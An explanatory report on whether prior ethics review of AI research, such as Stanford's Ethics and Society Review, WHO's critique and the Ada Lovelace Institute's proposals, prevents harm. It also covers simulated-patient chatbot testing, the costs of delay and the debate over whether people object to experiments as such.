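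Participants' professional knowledge helped them interpret the simulation results. Simulated patients liked the Character.AI "Psychologist" but often did badly afterwards. One clinician recognised this from the start of their own career, when clients had liked them but made little progress. Participants also wanted to know how human counsellors would have done, because they couldn't tell whether a high number of bad outcomes was the AI's fault or normal for such patients. Reviewers of the triage tool need the nurses' miss rate for the same reason.

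But Steenstra and colleagues reported how people rated the dashboard, not whether they judged the chatbots correctly. Trust also rose when participants heard how the researchers had checked the simulated patients. One red teamer went from doubting the data to calling it the most sophisticated they had seen. The checks were weaker than that praise suggests, because neither compared what happened to the simulated patients with what happens to real ones. One check showed that the simulated patients stayed in character, filling in questionnaires in ways that matched their assigned profiles. In the other, nine professionals and students rated their realism 3.77 out of 5.

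Leaving out the deliberately harmful chatbot, 13 of 150 simulated courses of treatment ended in suicide within about a month, which is far too many to be realistic. The booklet had the most harmful outcomes, at 489. Reviewers therefore shouldn't use these totals to predict how many real patients a chatbot would harm, but they could reasonably reject the Character.AI "Psychologist" after reading its conversations. Steenstra and colleagues similarly say the method can rule a system out but can't prove it safe.

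A hospital could test its reviewers, just as it tests the tool, by giving them simulation results from several systems, including one it knows to be dangerous, and seeing whether they reject that one. It could also ask for each reviewer's decision before the group discusses the results, so that a confident engineer doesn't talk a worried nurse out of an objection before it is recorded.

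## Does prior ethics review prevent harm, and what does it cost?

Ethics review clearly changes some plans, but how much harm it prevents is unknown because none of the evidence measures this. The evidence consists mainly of case histories, complaints about slow or conflicting decisions, and researchers' reports that review changed their designs.

It is hard to tell from case histories whether ethics review prevented harm. The IRB for the AMIE study approved a plan in which a physician watched every chat, but the team may have intended that from the start. The Zurich committee spotted the main problems with the Reddit experiment, but the researchers went ahead anyway. If a committee stops a study, nobody finds out how it would have affected people.

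Properly measuring whether review prevents harm would require comparing many similar pilots with and without it. Suppose 10% of unreviewed pilots seriously harm someone, and review halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 pilots in each group. If only 1% of unreviewed pilots cause serious harm, they would need about 4,700 in each.

AI conferences also review ethics, but only after researchers have done the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies of conference reviews didn't examine whether the reviews shape research.

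### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The most detailed evidence comes from Stanford University. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a panel they set up to consider risks to society, which IRBs are supposed to leave aside. Researchers who apply for funding from the university's AI institute must describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say how their design will reduce those risks.

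The institute first picks the projects it wants to fund. At least two panel members from different fields then read each proposal, and the panel can ask for a better plan. The institute releases no money until this process ends, but it still makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the small projects, panel members raised an issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned. They suggested a specific way to reduce a risk only six times.

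Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the answers they said the review had influenced the project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed straight away would do so only if required. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change. One engineer's team, which was working on the use of AI in buildings, was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Another researcher said the panel had raised concerns about data the team had already collected, so it was too late to change anything.

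The 58% figure is probably too high. Nobody had asked the researchers about their plans or attitudes before the review, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of being reviewed. The four specific changes are firmer evidence, but four may be an undercount, because six other researchers were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later.

How much a change protects people also varies. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel noticed that the software might learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out. The problem was with the software's target, as it was with the health score that predicted cost instead of need. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity and to test the tutors with diverse groups.

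Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, and warned that oppressive employers could use it to monitor their staff. The panel asked for specific design features to prevent this but, after discussion, accepted a promise to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper. That promise does little to protect workers, since an employer who buys a later version can ignore the papers.

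By November 2024, the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering $67 million of funding, according to a letter from its organisers and colleagues to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of the AI institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures show that a university can run such a review for years, but they count the risks people raised, not whether harm followed.

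The letter also describes a team building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for more help, although nobody required them to.

Other funders could copy the Stanford model. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme already had outside experts screen many proposals for ethical problems before funding them, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains. However, application forms often include questions about benefits to the public but little about harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that this gives researchers little incentive to mention what could go wrong.

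### WHO's criticisms of committees

WHO is more critical of ordinary research ethics committees. Its 2026 report says that they examine AI research too early, because some risks, such as bias, may appear only in later stages. Committees are supposed to keep checking a study while it runs, but they often neglect this because they lack resources. Amsterdam's pilot shows why this checking matters, since the bias in Smart Check changed direction only when the city tried the model on live applications.

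WHO also says that many committee members lack training in AI and have no money to consult outside experts. Many are volunteers with too many studies to read, so review can become a formality. One committee considered a tool for identifying bacteria and fungi from a collection of 25,000 microscope images. It asked how the team would keep doctors from relying on the tool during the research, and what safety standards would apply later. It could also have asked whether the tool would work for all patients and how doctors would avoid automation bias. Neither question requires a computer scientist, so a short list of standard questions would help a committee without an AI expert.

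If a study runs in several places, different committees may give researchers conflicting instructions. Companies may avoid review because they treat tests as product improvement, aren't used to review, or want to protect trade secrets. Some use in-house committees or pay outside ones, which WHO says can be a poor substitute.

The complaint that committees look at projects too early can be right, and Bernstein and colleagues can still be right that reflection on ethics should start before researchers have settled on their data and models. This is another reason to review a project twice.

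### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had made many of the same criticisms four years earlier in *Looking before we leap* (2022). Its report drew on published studies, workshops with 42 people and eight interviews, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The report also pointed out that ethics committees had approved research on software said to recognise homosexuality or criminality from images.

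The institute made eight recommendations:

- Committees should ask researchers for a statement of their work's wider effects on society.
- They should review high-risk projects at several stages.
- Their members should include people from different disciplines and people whom the research will affect.
- Universities and companies should train members and share what they learn.
- Companies should be more open about how their committees decide.
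- National research bodies should write common principles for AI research, a kind of "Belmont 2.0".
- Funders, journals and conferences should reward researchers who think about social effects.
- Institutions and funders should pay for the time and outside experts that review needs.

Stanford has gone furthest with the first of these, and started before the institute published its advice. The University of Oxford began reviewing its own committees in 2023. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop there in March 2024, where researchers and committee members suggested a standing panel of AI specialists, faster reviews and periodic checks on projects under way. They thought the existing ethical principles were still suitable. These ideas are sensible, but the workshop could not show whether a specialist panel catches more problems.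 WHO was still describing the same weaknesses in 2026, which suggests that change has been slow.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners also wrote six invented research proposals for training, which could help fill the gap in the evidence. Researchers could give the same proposals to 20 committees, then compare their decisions, how long they took and how many known flaws they found. A committee that misses obvious dangers on paper is unlikely to prevent them in a clinic, although this comparison would not measure harm avoided. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* also calls on committees to test how they add value.

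### The case against review

Critics object first that delay can also hurt people. Suppose 70% of the tools proposed to a hospital would each save one life a month, and the other 30% would each cause one death a month for six months before someone noticed. If review catches half the harmful tools, it saves an average of 0.9 lives per proposal (0.3 × 0.5 × 6). If it takes two months, the delay loses an average of 1.4 lives per proposal (0.7 × 2), because patients go without the good tools. In this example, review would have to be faster or catch more of the harmful tools to do more good than harm.

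| Share of harmful tools that review catches | Longest delay that is worth it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 days |
| 50% | 39 days |
| 90% | 69 days |

Without evidence on how much harm review avoids, nobody knows which row describes real committees. The result also depends on how good the tools are. If the good ones saved only a tenth as many lives, a review that caught half the harmful ones would be worth a wait of nearly 13 months. The Kenyan trial found no clear benefit to patients from a tool its clinics already trusted, so critics shouldn't assume that every month of delay leads to deaths.

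A second objection is that review protects institutions more than people. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that for some researchers, review has become a "tick box" exercise to get over a hurdle. A hospital worried about lawsuits may demand a longer consent form, which helps its lawyers more than its patients. Even at Stanford, 73% of those surveyed said the review made public criticism of their project less likely. Avoiding criticism often means avoiding harm too, but not when the harm is invisible, as when an eligible claimant gives up after a needless check.

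The third objection is that a careful trial gets more scrutiny than careless routine use. Under the Common Rule, managers may be able to switch on a triage tool for all their patients as quality improvement without committee review, but they probably need review for a randomised trial that exposes only half of them. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that hospitals could, and perhaps should, evaluate every electronic decision aid, and notes that hospitals would introduce some changes to ordinary care without ethical approval anyway.

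### Do people object to experiments as such?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that the public may apply the same double standard. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, including health professionals. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, put up posters, or ran a randomised experiment to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

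The researchers found the same pattern in most of the other topics they tested. For two ways of enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19% of people objected to each one and 37% objected to comparing them. There was no clear difference for basic income. Concern about consent explains part of the effect. In the four studies where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had been asked or told, compared with under 1% of those who read about a policy, even though the policies were also imposed without consent.

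Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that more people can reject an experiment than reject either of its options, even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns one of them at random is unacceptable to 60%. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the option each person likes least.

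Most participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings, partly from a new survey of 99 people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 and the least-liked option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. Dietvorst and colleagues had other objections to the remaining two scenarios. In the hospital scenario, for instance, participants learn only from the experiment that the director knows of two ways to prevent deadly infections and is withholding one from some patients.

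Meyer's team then had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people can object to an experiment while approving of both options, a result the dessert example can't explain.

The dispute continued in 2023, when Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and got the same result. They then ran six modified versions and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the new versions changed too many things at once and that some of the measures did show the effect.

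Some people seem to object to experiments as such, but it's unclear how many, or when. These studies also asked people about short invented stories, so they can't show that ethics committees block good trials. The practical danger is that officials who expect objections will skip the trial or run it in secret. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes this warning from Meyer's team.

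For decision support, the argument applies best to a comparison of two tools that hospitals already use safely. It is weaker for a new triage tool, because introducing the tool for everyone would also be objectionable.

### How well the defenders' replies work

The usual reply to complaints about delay is to scale review to risk. At Oxford, a small group, often just the chair and the committee's staff, reviews low-risk projects, and the full committee reviews the rest. Some participants in the workshop that Kerasidou and colleagues describe feared that committees would be too strict with anything involving AI, and said the use of AI alone shouldn't determine the level of scrutiny.

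This works well for a study in which nurses rate invented cases, but it doesn't speed up the review of a triage tool, where both delay and mistakes can lead to deaths. The committee could quickly approve a silent trial of the tool and examine the plan for the pilot while the trial runs. The review would then add little delay, because the hospital needs the silent trial's results anyway. As with Meta's internal reviews, someone outside the team should decide which projects are low-risk.

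A standing panel of AI specialists would partly address WHO's complaint about expertise and save each committee from having to find an expert for each review. Small hospitals could share a panel. But the committee would still need a domain expert, such as a nurse, and specialists may hesitate to criticise colleagues, which is why Stanford's panel keeps its first round of comments anonymous.

A simpler remedy for conflicting decisions is to let one committee review a study for every site. The FDA has issued guidance on this for research at several centres. But if that committee misses a danger, no other committee will catch it. Each site should at least confirm that it has the staff to supervise the test.

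Even faster and more expert review can still put protecting the institution ahead of protecting participants. Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research afterwards as well as beforehand. If committees also had to publish what they approved and what happened to the participants, they would have more reason to focus on results rather than paperwork. Including patients or claimants on committees would also help. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that Stanford's panel, which consists of academics, lacks members from affected communities.

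The best answer to the objection about routine use is to review risky tools whether managers call the project research or quality improvement. Managers could then no longer avoid review by skipping the trial. But committees would have more work, and WHO warns that a broader mandate could overwhelm them. Broader review is realistic only if institutions pay for the extra time and committees spend less time on harmless projects.

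None of these changes affects a company that never applies for review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy Stanford by tying review to something their teams need, such as permission to hire staff, but each company would still be in charge of its own review. Hospitals and public agencies have more leverage, because they can refuse to buy or pilot a tool until an independent committee has reviewed the plan.
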